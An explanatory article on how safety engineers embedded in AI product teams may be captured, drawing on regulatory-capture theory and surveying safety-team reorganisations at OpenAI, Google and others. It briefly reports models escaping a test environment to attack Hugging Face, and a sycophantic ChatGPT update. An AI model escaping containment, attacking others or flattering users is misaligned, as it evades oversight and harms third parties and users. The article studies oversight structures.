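# Capture of Embedded Safety Staff by the Product Teams They Sit In

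## What is capture of embedded safety staff?

AI companies employ safety staff to find out how a model could do harm and to argue for changing or delaying a release that looks too dangerous. Some work in a central safety group. Others are embedded in the team that builds or ships the model, so that they can give advice while the design can still change. Embedding can lead to capture, in which safety staff gradually come to judge risk, or at least report it, the way the team would like, without evidence that the risk has shrunk. The term comes from the study of government regulators, and a close precedent is a warning about risk managers in banks.

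Hanne, a hypothetical safety engineer, works at a company that makes a chat assistant. She belongs to the central safety group, her home function, but sits with the forty people preparing the assistant's next version, her host team. She reports to two managers. A solid line on the organisation chart connects her to the manager who decides her appraisal, the periodic review that affects pay, promotion and dismissal. A dotted line connects her to a manager whom the company only consults or informs. Hanne's solid line runs to the head of her host team, though another firm might draw it to the home function.

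In her first week she reads the training plan, which the central group would not have seen for months. The new assistant will read users' mail, so she sets a written standard that strangers' attempts to trick it into revealing private details should succeed no more than 1% of the time. By the third month the engineers bring her problems without being asked. One mentions over lunch that the assistant can send mail without checking with the user, and they add a confirmation step that afternoon.

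In the eleventh month, Hanne runs her test with 300 trick messages, and the assistant leaks in 12 cases, or 4%. The engineers, whom she now likes and trusts, tell her that 100 of the messages are contrived and that no real attacker would write them. She drops those messages, which removes nine of the leaks and leaves 3 in 200, or 1.5%. The company then holds its launch review, the meeting (in some firms a chain of sign-offs) at which it decides whether to release the assistant. In her first week Hanne would have asked for a delay, but she now writes that the rate is close to the standard and the risk acceptable with monitoring. The same sentence goes into the system card, the public document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, its safety tests and their results.

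It is unclear from the story whether the team has captured her. The engineers may have been right about attackers, or she may have feared her manager, wanted a promotion, or come to think of the launch as her own.

### The case for embedding

In *Managing Risks*, Kaplan and Mikes (2012) argue that companies should handle the risks they take on purpose, for a return, according to how fast those risks change. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA division that builds spacecraft, much of the risk comes from known laws of nature and changes slowly, so a review board of independent experts can keep up by meeting once or twice a year. The board sets the financial reserve for each component, from 10 to 20% for a simple extension of an earlier mission to 50 to 75% for something wholly new. The laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not fund the reserve.

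A single deal can change a bank's exposure, so a board that meets twice a year would always respond too late. JP Morgan Private Bank therefore placed risk managers among its investment staff in 2007, reporting both to the line executives and to a central, independent risk function. Gregoriy Zhikarev, one of these risk managers, told Kaplan and Mikes about portfolio managers who bring him three trades that all add to the same kind of risk. Nine times out of ten, the portfolio manager says this wasn't the intention, and the two of them redesign the trades before any are made.

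That is one man's account of his own job, and Harvard Business Review's *Managing Risks* (2012) later carried an editors' note that JP Morgan had revealed significant trading losses at one of its units. The argument about timing still holds well enough. Hanne's confirmation step took an afternoon in the third month but might have taken weeks after the launch review. A model in development also changes from week to week, so it is more like the bank than the spacecraft.

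Kaplan and Mikes wrote that the chief danger of embedding risk managers is that they "go native", aligning themselves with the inner circle of the business unit and becoming "deal makers rather than deal questioners". They made the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief executive, responsible for preventing this. They did not estimate how often it happens or say how to notice it.

### Where the idea comes from

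The suspicion that overseers come to share the views of those they oversee is much older. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he expected the regulating commission to take "the business and railroad view of things" more and more as it aged. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) cautions that scholars have long cited the letter as proof of capture, when it is only the prediction of one observer who may have had a stake in the matter.

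The economic theory of capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry wants something only the state can supply, such as a bar on new competitors, and has the political means to get it. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were tighter where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks threatened the railroads most. Officials' sincere beliefs play almost no part in this account. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

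The legal scholar James Kwak extended the idea of capture to what regulators believe. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators repeatedly sided with the banks, and many of them may have sincerely believed that free markets served the public. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, proposed that industry can shape regulators' beliefs through shared, unspoken understandings. Regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, look up to, or know socially. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive of the institution mistook one person in the room for a visitor, and that person replied, "No, I'm one of you." The person worked for the bank's regular regulator, which keeps staff on site at large institutions. One remark proves little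 about how that person supervised the bank, but they sat among the people they oversaw, as Hanne does.

Kwak did not claim to have proved his thesis. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (Kwak, 2013), he recalled that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. None of these writers studied AI developers. Stigler relied on statistics about whole industries, Kwak on laboratory psychology and anecdote, and Kaplan and Mikes on field visits to companies. Their work describes a mechanism to look for but doesn't measure how common it is among safety engineers.

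### An exact definition

An embedded safety staff member is captured when their judgments or reports shift lastingly toward the interests of the product team they sit in, and the evidence about risk does not justify the shift.

The word "lasting" excludes a tired concession on the night before a deadline. "Judgments or reports" covers both an engineer who has changed her mind and one who has changed only what she writes down. What people think and what they report can differ widely. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), a study of Australian nursing home inspectors, found that captured attitudes explained little of how tough the inspectors were in actual enforcement, so an inspector may think like the industry and still write up violations.

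Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test for regulators. They require that regulation move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They include intent because they think people diagnose capture far too easily, by seeing that an industry gained and concluding that it caused the outcome. Intent fits a host team badly, though, because its members influence Hanne through everyday contact, such as having lunch with her, rather than by lobbying. Leaving intent out makes the accusation easier to bring, so the definition has to rely more on its clause about evidence. Anyone who says the team captured Hanne must say what leak rate the evidence supported, show that her report moved away from it, and identify something in the host team that plausibly moved it, since a launch that suited the team is not enough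 to show capture.

Capture also comes in degrees; Moss and Carpenter, later in the same volume, call it "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". They call capture weak when regulation still does more good than having none, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing it. Hanne was only weakly captured when she still got the confirmation step into the product. If she were strongly captured, her signature would do net harm, because launch reviewers would be less careful as they relied on a check that no longer takes place.

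### Fear, exchange and conversion

The shift can come about in three ways, and Hanne's sentence for the launch review would read the same in all of them.

One is silence from fear. Hanne still thinks 4% is the honest figure but keeps it to herself because the head of the host team can hurt her. People of good character can do this. Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, modelled policy makers whom pressure groups can harass, and concluded that "honest and able leaders might implement bad policies". A frightened person's private view differs from their official one, and the difference can show up in a notebook with the 4% in it, a worried message to a friend in the home function, or a different answer in an anonymous survey. The remedy is a safe way to escalate, which means taking an unresolved objection to someone above or outside the host team, together with a solid reporting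 line to someone outside that team.

People also keep quiet for other reasons. Knoll and colleagues (2021) validated a questionnaire, with 8,222 respondents in 33 countries, that distinguishes four motives for silence: fear, resignation, concern for others and self-interest. An engineer who has stopped raising concerns out of resignation, because nothing ever follows, probably needs replies to her objections more than protection.

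Embedded safety staff may agree with the host team because they hope it will help their careers. Hanne's host team will pick a new lead in the spring, and she has noticed that people who block launches do not become leads. This can influence her even if nobody offers her anything. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that the prospect of a later industry job can likewise sway a regulator without any explicit offer, since both sides know from past cases what usually happens. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. Ordinary anti-corruption rules miss this kind of influence because there is no such agreement to find. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, model bribes and threats as separate tools that the same group can use together, and a manager who controls Hanne's appraisal has a mild version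 of both.

The remaining sign is a pattern over time in which reports soften before appraisal rounds, or on exactly the results that matter to a manager with a job to offer. The remedy is to take control of these rewards away from the host team. An anonymous hotline would not help, because Hanne does not want to call it.

In sincere conversion, the embedded staff member believes what she wrote and would say the same to a friend or in an anonymous survey. Protecting her therefore doesn't change her conclusions, and moving her appraisal to the home function may come too late. The shift in her judgment shows only when it is compared with someone else's, such as that of a colleague who reads the same 300 results without knowing the team. The remedy has to either bring in another person's judgment or end her posting before her own shifts.

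The social psychologist Herbert Kelman's work gives some reason to expect these different traces. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) distinguishes compliance, where a person goes along for reward or to avoid punishment, from identification, where she does so to maintain a relationship that is part of how she sees herself, and from internalization, where the new position fits her own values. In an experiment he published in 1958, Black college freshmen heard a taped interview about the Supreme Court's ruling on school segregation. Depending on the group, the speaker came across as having power over them, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then completed three questionnaires about their views, one under the speaker's surveillance, one after only being reminded of the speaker, and one with neither. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed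 a change of view only under surveillance. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed it only when they had the speaker in mind, and those who heard the credible speaker showed it on all three questionnaires.

Fear and exchange are both compliance in Kelman's terms, so an engineer swayed by either should stop siding with the team when the host manager cannot see her answer. An engineer converted through attachment to the team may drift back after she leaves, while one who has made its view part of her own values probably will not. Kelman's evidence comes from a single taped talk, which is very different from a year in a team, and real cases can combine these forms of influence. Among the Australian inspectors, hoping for a job in the industry predicted identifying with it and sympathising with its problems, which suggests that exchange can develop into belief.

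### What only looks like capture

A company can ship a bad release even when none of its safety staff have been captured. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it sycophantic, or too quick to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI said that May that some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because its own evaluations looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was putting those results ahead of the testers' judgment. Wherever the testers sat in the company, they had kept their judgment and voiced their concern, but the people deciding gave it too little weight.

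OpenAI also admits in the same post that it had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although it was researching related problems. When nobody has checked for a problem, because they lacked staff or didn't foresee it, the host team has no safety judgment to influence. More staff and more tests would help with this simpler kind of failure, but a new reporting line might not.

Persuasion by good evidence is harder to distinguish from capture, because both look the same from outside. Hanne arrives with one view and leaves with her colleagues'. The difference is in what changed her mind. If the engineers showed her the records of a thousand real attacks, none of them anything like the 100 messages she dropped, then she learned something and the lower figure is the better one. If they only assured her that real attacks look different, and she would have asked a stranger for the records,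 her change of view is not justified. The outcome of the launch cannot settle which of these happened. Kwak argues of bank deregulation that outcomes are a matter of probability, so a bad one does not prove that the decision was bad.

### Borderline cases

Suppose Hanne lets three small problems pass in the spring so that the team will listen to her about a large one in the autumn. Her motive is safety, and good negotiators do something similar. Whether this is capture depends on what she reports. If she writes the three problems down but doesn't fight over them, the launch review still has an accurate picture of the risk. If she leaves them out, and keeps doing so, her reports have shifted toward the host team's interests without evidence to justify the shift, which is capture even though she means well.

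Or suppose the 1% standard was a poor one, which she copied from another product in her first week because she had to write something. Accepting 1.5% then moves her toward the team's interests, but she had no evidence for 1% either. A change of mind counts as capture only if it departs from what the evidence supported. She could also make the opposite mistake and keep defending the 1% after everyone has forgotten which leaks it was supposed to prevent. This is goal displacement, in which the measure replaces the purpose.

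In the Australian study, tougher inspectors were more likely than softer ones to leave the agency over time. A group of safety staff could become more lenient in the same way without any member's judgment changing. This would fall outside the definition of capture, and protecting or rotating the remaining staff would not restore the lost severity. The firm would have to find out why the others had left.

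## Where do AI developers place their safety staff?

How much a host team can influence someone like Hanne depends partly on who manages her, and AI companies rarely publish their reporting lines. Outsiders learn of them from leaked memos, former employees and company statements disputing news stories. OpenAI's lines are the best documented, because the company reorganised its safety staff at least five times between May 2024 and July 2026 and journalists followed the changes. Reporters have also covered several moves at Google. Public statements from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe posts and committees more than reporting lines.

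### OpenAI's separate teams

At the end of 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work among three groups, according to the news item *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the models' risks, and Superalignment looked for ways to align future AI that surpasses humans. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power.

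OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, from the technology news site TNW. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, later said that other teams were doing part of Superalignment's work, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an item in the coverage of Elon Musk's legal fight with the company.

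Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 staff there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can, and that only about 16 remained by August. He didn't think anyone had coordinated the departures: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." If this one former employee's count is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of these staff in a few months, which could have made its safety work more lenient even if no one's judgment changed.

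In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned as head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team and absorbed it into others. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but that Brundage did not say where the rest of the staff were going.

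OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that by February 2026 the company had moved all seven employees to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who had led them, became "chief futurist". TNW calls the team Superalignment's successor, but that seems overstated, because the team had only seven people, a different job and no comparable claim on computing power.

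All three teams had been somewhat separate from the work of shipping products, and OpenAI spread their remaining members across other groups. Some of those people may now be embedded staff in the sense used here, but that depends on whether their new teams build or ship models, and OpenAI has given few details. Separate teams had problems too. One former employee complained that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", so the employee could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. The complaint appears in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, about a change of leadership at Preparedness in April 2025.

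### Safety under research

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to oversee the safety teams directly, but gave this up before the changes of July 2026 to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report in The Information, safety passed to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president.

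In July Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head, reporting to Glaese. Zeff, who saw the memo, reported these changes in Wired. The blogger aidatumpoint writes in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Chen.

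Safety was already under the chief research officer before July. The new arrangement put an executive who is also responsible for research between the chief research officer and the head of safety. An engineer in Hanne's position could have a solid reporting line to Jain, entirely inside the home function, and still be three steps below the executive in charge of producing the models. JP Morgan's embedded risk managers, by contrast, also reported to a central risk function that was independent of the business.

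Chen attributed the change to the pace of work. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly", which made safety harder to coordinate than ever. In a statement to Wired, he said that integrating safety work with model development would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Kaplan and Mikes made much the same argument for embedding a bank's risk managers.

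Critics, whom TNW does not name, answer that a safety team inside research loses independence and will find it harder to delay or stop a launch than a team that reports directly to the top. They have a point, because Glaese, if she is responsible for both safety and research, can settle a dispute over a launch herself without anyone higher up hearing of it. With separate bosses, the dispute would have to go to someone above both. She may well decide in favour of safety, since she ran alignment research before she took the wider job, but shorter release cycles mean that she has to make this choice more often.

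Separate status doesn't guarantee influence either. OpenAI's Superalignment team had prominent leaders and a promised fifth of the company's computing power, but Leike still left saying that products came first. OpenAI also has a review process that doesn't depend entirely on the reporting line. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group that reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can overrule the group.

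### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over this work, with biological risk and cybersecurity going to different people. OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

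OpenAI denied part of the story. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and TNW added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". When TNW published the denial, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

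In both accounts, different people lead on different risks, and TNW notes that this division is not in dispute. The accounts differ over whether a Preparedness team still exists. The risk of capture depends more on where these leaders work and what "reporting to" means. If they sit with model developers but Jain decides their pay and promotion, they have more protection than Hanne. If Jain has only a dotted line to them, they are in the same position as Hanne. OpenAI's statement doesn't specify which arrangement applies.

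It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has a Head of Preparedness. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, has moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and the spokesperson named Jain but no new head for Scandinaro's old team. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, lists the Head of Preparedness separately from the Head of Safety Systems among the people who may propose changes to the rules. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, one fewer senior person has the explicit job of asking for stricter rules.

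CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, quotes Brockman defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW adds that the company calls the change streamlining and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. TNW also gives an argument for the change, which is that warnings can pile up unread in a central team, whereas an expert working beside the engineers can get something changed. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks together, and outsiders no longer know whom to hold responsible when a warning gets lost.

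According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Heidecke and Achiam left that summer, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. If OpenAI's safety reviews become weaker, it will be hard to tell whether the new reporting line or the loss of experienced people was responsible.

### The slowdown in August

Soon after these changes, OpenAI slowed its own work. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own framework. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI described the measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*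 (2026) and said that the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that a company which puts safety under research will no longer stop for anything, because OpenAI stopped within weeks at considerable expense. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision. Jain's staff, the security team or Altman may have pressed for it. Under the new rules, a serious alarm goes to the safety, security and research teams together, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a danger within 30 minutes. Embedded staff could play a large part in that process or hardly any.

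The August slowdown also happened in unusual circumstances. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company and members of Congress were demanding answers, so few people inside the company probably needed persuading that something was wrong. Capture would be more likely to show in a case like Hanne's, where the leak rate is slightly above the standard, no outsider knows about it and the launch is next week. The slowdown provides very little evidence about such cases.

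### Google moves a team to its lobbying arm

In 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group.

In August 2026 Google told a roughly 90-person AI responsibility unit that it would move from DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google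 refused. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who saw the internal email, first reported the move, and Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises the story. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September, as part of a wider reorganisation.

Google's stated reason was that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. It had justified the 2024 move as a way to bring staff closer to the models. Both reasons can be sensible, since a company may want expertise near the engineers at one time and consistent standards at another. But the staff who objected were worried about losing the access that Google had once said they needed.

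Global Affairs does not build or ship models, so strictly speaking the move makes these people less embedded, and they will probably feel less pressure from any one launch. But they now belong to a division whose lobbyists have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and a frightening test result makes that harder. A tester could come to see results as the lobbyists do, much as Hanne might come to see them as her engineers do. The pressure might affect what Google publishes more than what it builds. This is a guess based on the division's purpose, since the reports describe staff fears before the move but not what happened after it.

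Google has put reviewers in its Global Affairs division before. Its Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the company's AI principles, was part of a compliance office there. In early 2024 the team lost its leader and Google restructured it, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

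### Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who checks whether the company follows its published rules on dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. He was then in charge of both scientific progress and the rules that might slow it. Glaese has a similar combination of duties at OpenAI. Kaplan had more standing than any embedded engineer, but an outsider could not tell from the officer's title alone that he also had a research job.

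Microsoft comes closest to describing embedding as a deliberate policy. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote in a 2021 blog post that the company used a "hub-and-spoke" model. A central Office of Responsible AI set the rules, and "champions" in the engineering and sales teams helped colleagues apply them. Unlike Hanne, a champion could be someone whose main job was something else, which would give the host team even more influence over their career.

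Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research teams, product teams and other reviewers assess a model's risks. A leadership group then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in its risk management framework of August 2025 that it intended to appoint an owner for each major risk. Naming an owner makes it clear whom to ask about a risk, but that person may still not be free to give an unwelcome answer.

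These descriptions are between one and five years old, and any of the four companies may have reorganised since. They cover who sets rules and approves releases, but not who writes an ordinary safety engineer's appraisal, which companies have little reason to announce.

### Three earlier cases

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers turn the company's AI principles into features. It had about 30 people in 2020, but that October Microsoft moved most of them to other parts of the company and left about seven. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton described the change in Platformer in March 2023, using a recording of a meeting where John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained it to the team. He said that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He told the team it was not going away, but that more of its effort would go into the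 individual product teams.

The small group that remained struggled to carry out its plans, and Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Microsoft still had the Office of Responsible AI to write rules, but it had lost a team that worked on how designers applied them. Schiffer and Newton tell the story mostly from the perspective of the people who lost out. The recording is unusually strong evidence for their account of why the 2020 move happened, but it doesn't show how the people who went to product teams later behaved.

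Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on election interference and other political harms. In December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, the company moved it into a larger group, Central Integrity. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Civic Integrity, left the company in 2021. Frances Haugen, a former member of the team who gave internal documents to the press, said on television in October 2021 that Facebook had dissolved it. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, replied that the company had integrated the team so that methods developed for elections could help elsewhere, for instance with health misinformation. The dispute over Preparedness was nearly identical. In both cases, the company and its critics were each describing the change accurately, because the work continued but the team no longer existed in its earlier form. Facebook is a weaker example of embedding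 than Microsoft because Central Integrity was itself a safety group.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. This is the clearest case of safety staff joining a product team, but nobody outside Meta has shown whether the people who moved made its chatbots safer, lost their independence, or both.

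### What an organisation chart can show

A reporting line shows who can reward or punish a safety engineer, and so how exposed she is to capture. Finding out whether capture has happened would require records of her judgments from before and after she joined the host team. Outsiders have no such records for any of the reorganisations at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta.

News coverage also gives a skewed sample. Reporters hear about a reorganisation when people are unhappy enough to talk, but seldom hear about a safety engineer who has worked contentedly in a product team for years. That engineer may be doing excellent work or may have stopped raising objections.

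## How do deadlines and metrics replace a safety goal?

The tests and dates in the launch plan determine what Hanne does all week. Even if the manager who can reward her is outside the host team, she could end up working to pass a test instead of finding out whether the assistant is dangerous. Sociologists call this goal displacement, and they described it in political parties and government offices long before language models existed.

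### Parties, rules and a dam-building agency

The sociologist Robert Michels saw a means replace a goal in European socialist parties before the First World War. Workers needed organisation to achieve anything, so the parties hired salaried officials and, from 1906, ran a school in Berlin to train them. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties* (1911), Michels writes that party members came to treat organisation, their only means of reaching socialism, as if it contained the revolution. When democracy inside the party got in the way of organisation, even the radicals preferred to give up democracy. Michels expected normal growth to leave the most revolutionary party with "an indelible stamp of conservatism". He called his findings a law, though he drew them mostly from socialist parties and trade unions.

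In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton described how the same thing happens to rules. An office needs staff who apply its rules reliably, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. Over time, they come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them in cases the rules' writers never foresaw. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States.

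In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and tried to develop a poor region. To win local support, it let the region's agricultural colleges run much of its farm programme. The colleges had close ties to better-off farmers, and the agency, under their influence, cut back its plans for public land around the reservoirs and opposed other federal agencies that helped poorer farmers. Selznick called this cooptation. He still warned against separating an organisation's means from its moral ends fifty years later, in a talk reprinted as *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Selznick, 2015). *Power Plays*, a later history of the agency, puts more weight on the political conflicts of the New Deal, so the bargain with the colleges may be only part of the explanation.

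Selznick's case is the most similar to embedding. Hanne needs the host team's engineers and computing time to run her tests, and each time the team helps her, it gains some say in what she tests.

### How a test takes over

Hanne's company hired her to find serious harms. Nobody can schedule that work or tell when it is finished, so in her first week she sets a standard she can measure, the 1% limit on leaks. This standard leaves out a lot, such as an assistant deleting the wrong mail. Hanne knows this, and for now the leak rate is only one of the things she looks at.

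The company then makes the 1% a condition for launch. This gives her power, because the team cannot ship at 4%. It also gives the engineers a reason to train the assistant on messages very similar to her 300, or to argue about which of the 300 should count. Either response may make the leak rate fall faster than the danger does.

Next, the company announces a launch date. Training runs late, but the company keeps the date because other firms have planned around it, so testing shrinks from four weeks to one. The 300 messages are compulsory and take up most of that week. Hanne saves time by dropping her open-ended search for problems nobody has listed.

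By now Hanne's colleagues ask her only whether the assistant will pass by Friday, and her manager judges her work by the same standard. If she finds a new kind of failure on Thursday, it looks like a delay. Every decision along the way was reasonable, and she may still believe that serious harms are what matter. If she then repeatedly reports a pass as evidence of safety in areas the test never covered, the team has captured her.

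### Ten hours of work

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no exam measured well.

In a simplified version of the model, a worker spends *m* hours on a measured task and *u* hours on an unmeasured one. Her pay is *ax* + *b*, where *x* is the measured result (which depends on *m*, with some random error), *a* is the reward for each unit of it, and *b* is a fixed salary. The effort reduces her well-being by *C*(*m* + *u*), so an hour is equally tiring on either task. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people like working up to a point, and will put in some hours for a salary alone.

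If *a* is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide those hours as her employer asks. If *a* is above zero, only hours on the measured task earn her anything, and hours on the other task are just as tiring, so *u* falls to zero. Holmström and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the job is worthless without it, the best contract of this form does not reward measured results. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

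Real engineers usually care about both tasks, which weakens the result. Suppose Hanne has ten hours to divide between clearing a launch checklist and searching for unknown failures. She does the most useful things first, so the first hour on either task gives users 10 points of protection, the second 9, and so on down to 1. She values a point for users as much as a point for herself. Without any reward, she spends five hours on each task, and users get 40 + 40 = 80 points.

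Now her manager adds a reward worth 4 points to her for each hour of checklist work. A sixth hour on the checklist brings her 5 + 4 = 9 points, while the hour of searching she gives up was worth 6. A seventh hour brings 8 points in place of 7. An eighth would bring 7 in place of 8, so she stops at seven hours, though a larger reward would shift more of her time from searching to the checklist.

| Reward per checklist hour | Hours on checklist | Hours searching | Protection for users |
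|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 76 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 55 |

The small reward reduces users' protection only slightly, but the largest reduces it by almost a third. A manager who sees only the checklist would think Hanne's work had doubled.

A deadline can do similar damage even without a reward. If the checklist is compulsory and takes six hours, Hanne has four of her ten hours left for searching, and users get 79 points. If the launch date leaves her six hours in total, she does no searching and users get 45. She could have given them 54 by spending three hours on each task, but the launch rules don't allow it.

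The two tasks don't always compete. Holmström and Milgrom give a formula for the best reward when the worker does some of both tasks. Its numerator is *B*ₘ − *B*ᵤ × *C*ₘᵤ/*C*ᵤᵤ, where the *B* terms are what a little more of each task is worth to the employer. *C*ₘᵤ is positive when work on one task makes the other harder for the worker, and negative when it makes the other easier. If trick messages show Hanne where the assistant gets confused, checklist work makes her search easier, so *C*ₘᵤ is negative and the reward should be higher. In the last week before a launch, the tasks probably do compete, so the reward should be lower. Holmström and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

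They cite evidence that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory, but selling electronics is very different from safety testing. Hanne gets no commission on her tests either, although her manager's praise and [what her appraisal rewards] can have much the same effect. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described moving from narrow models of performance pay to broader ones in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial instruments.

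### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. The release was the first big chance to apply the company's new procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. That July, the Washington Post published an account of the testing based on three anonymous people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

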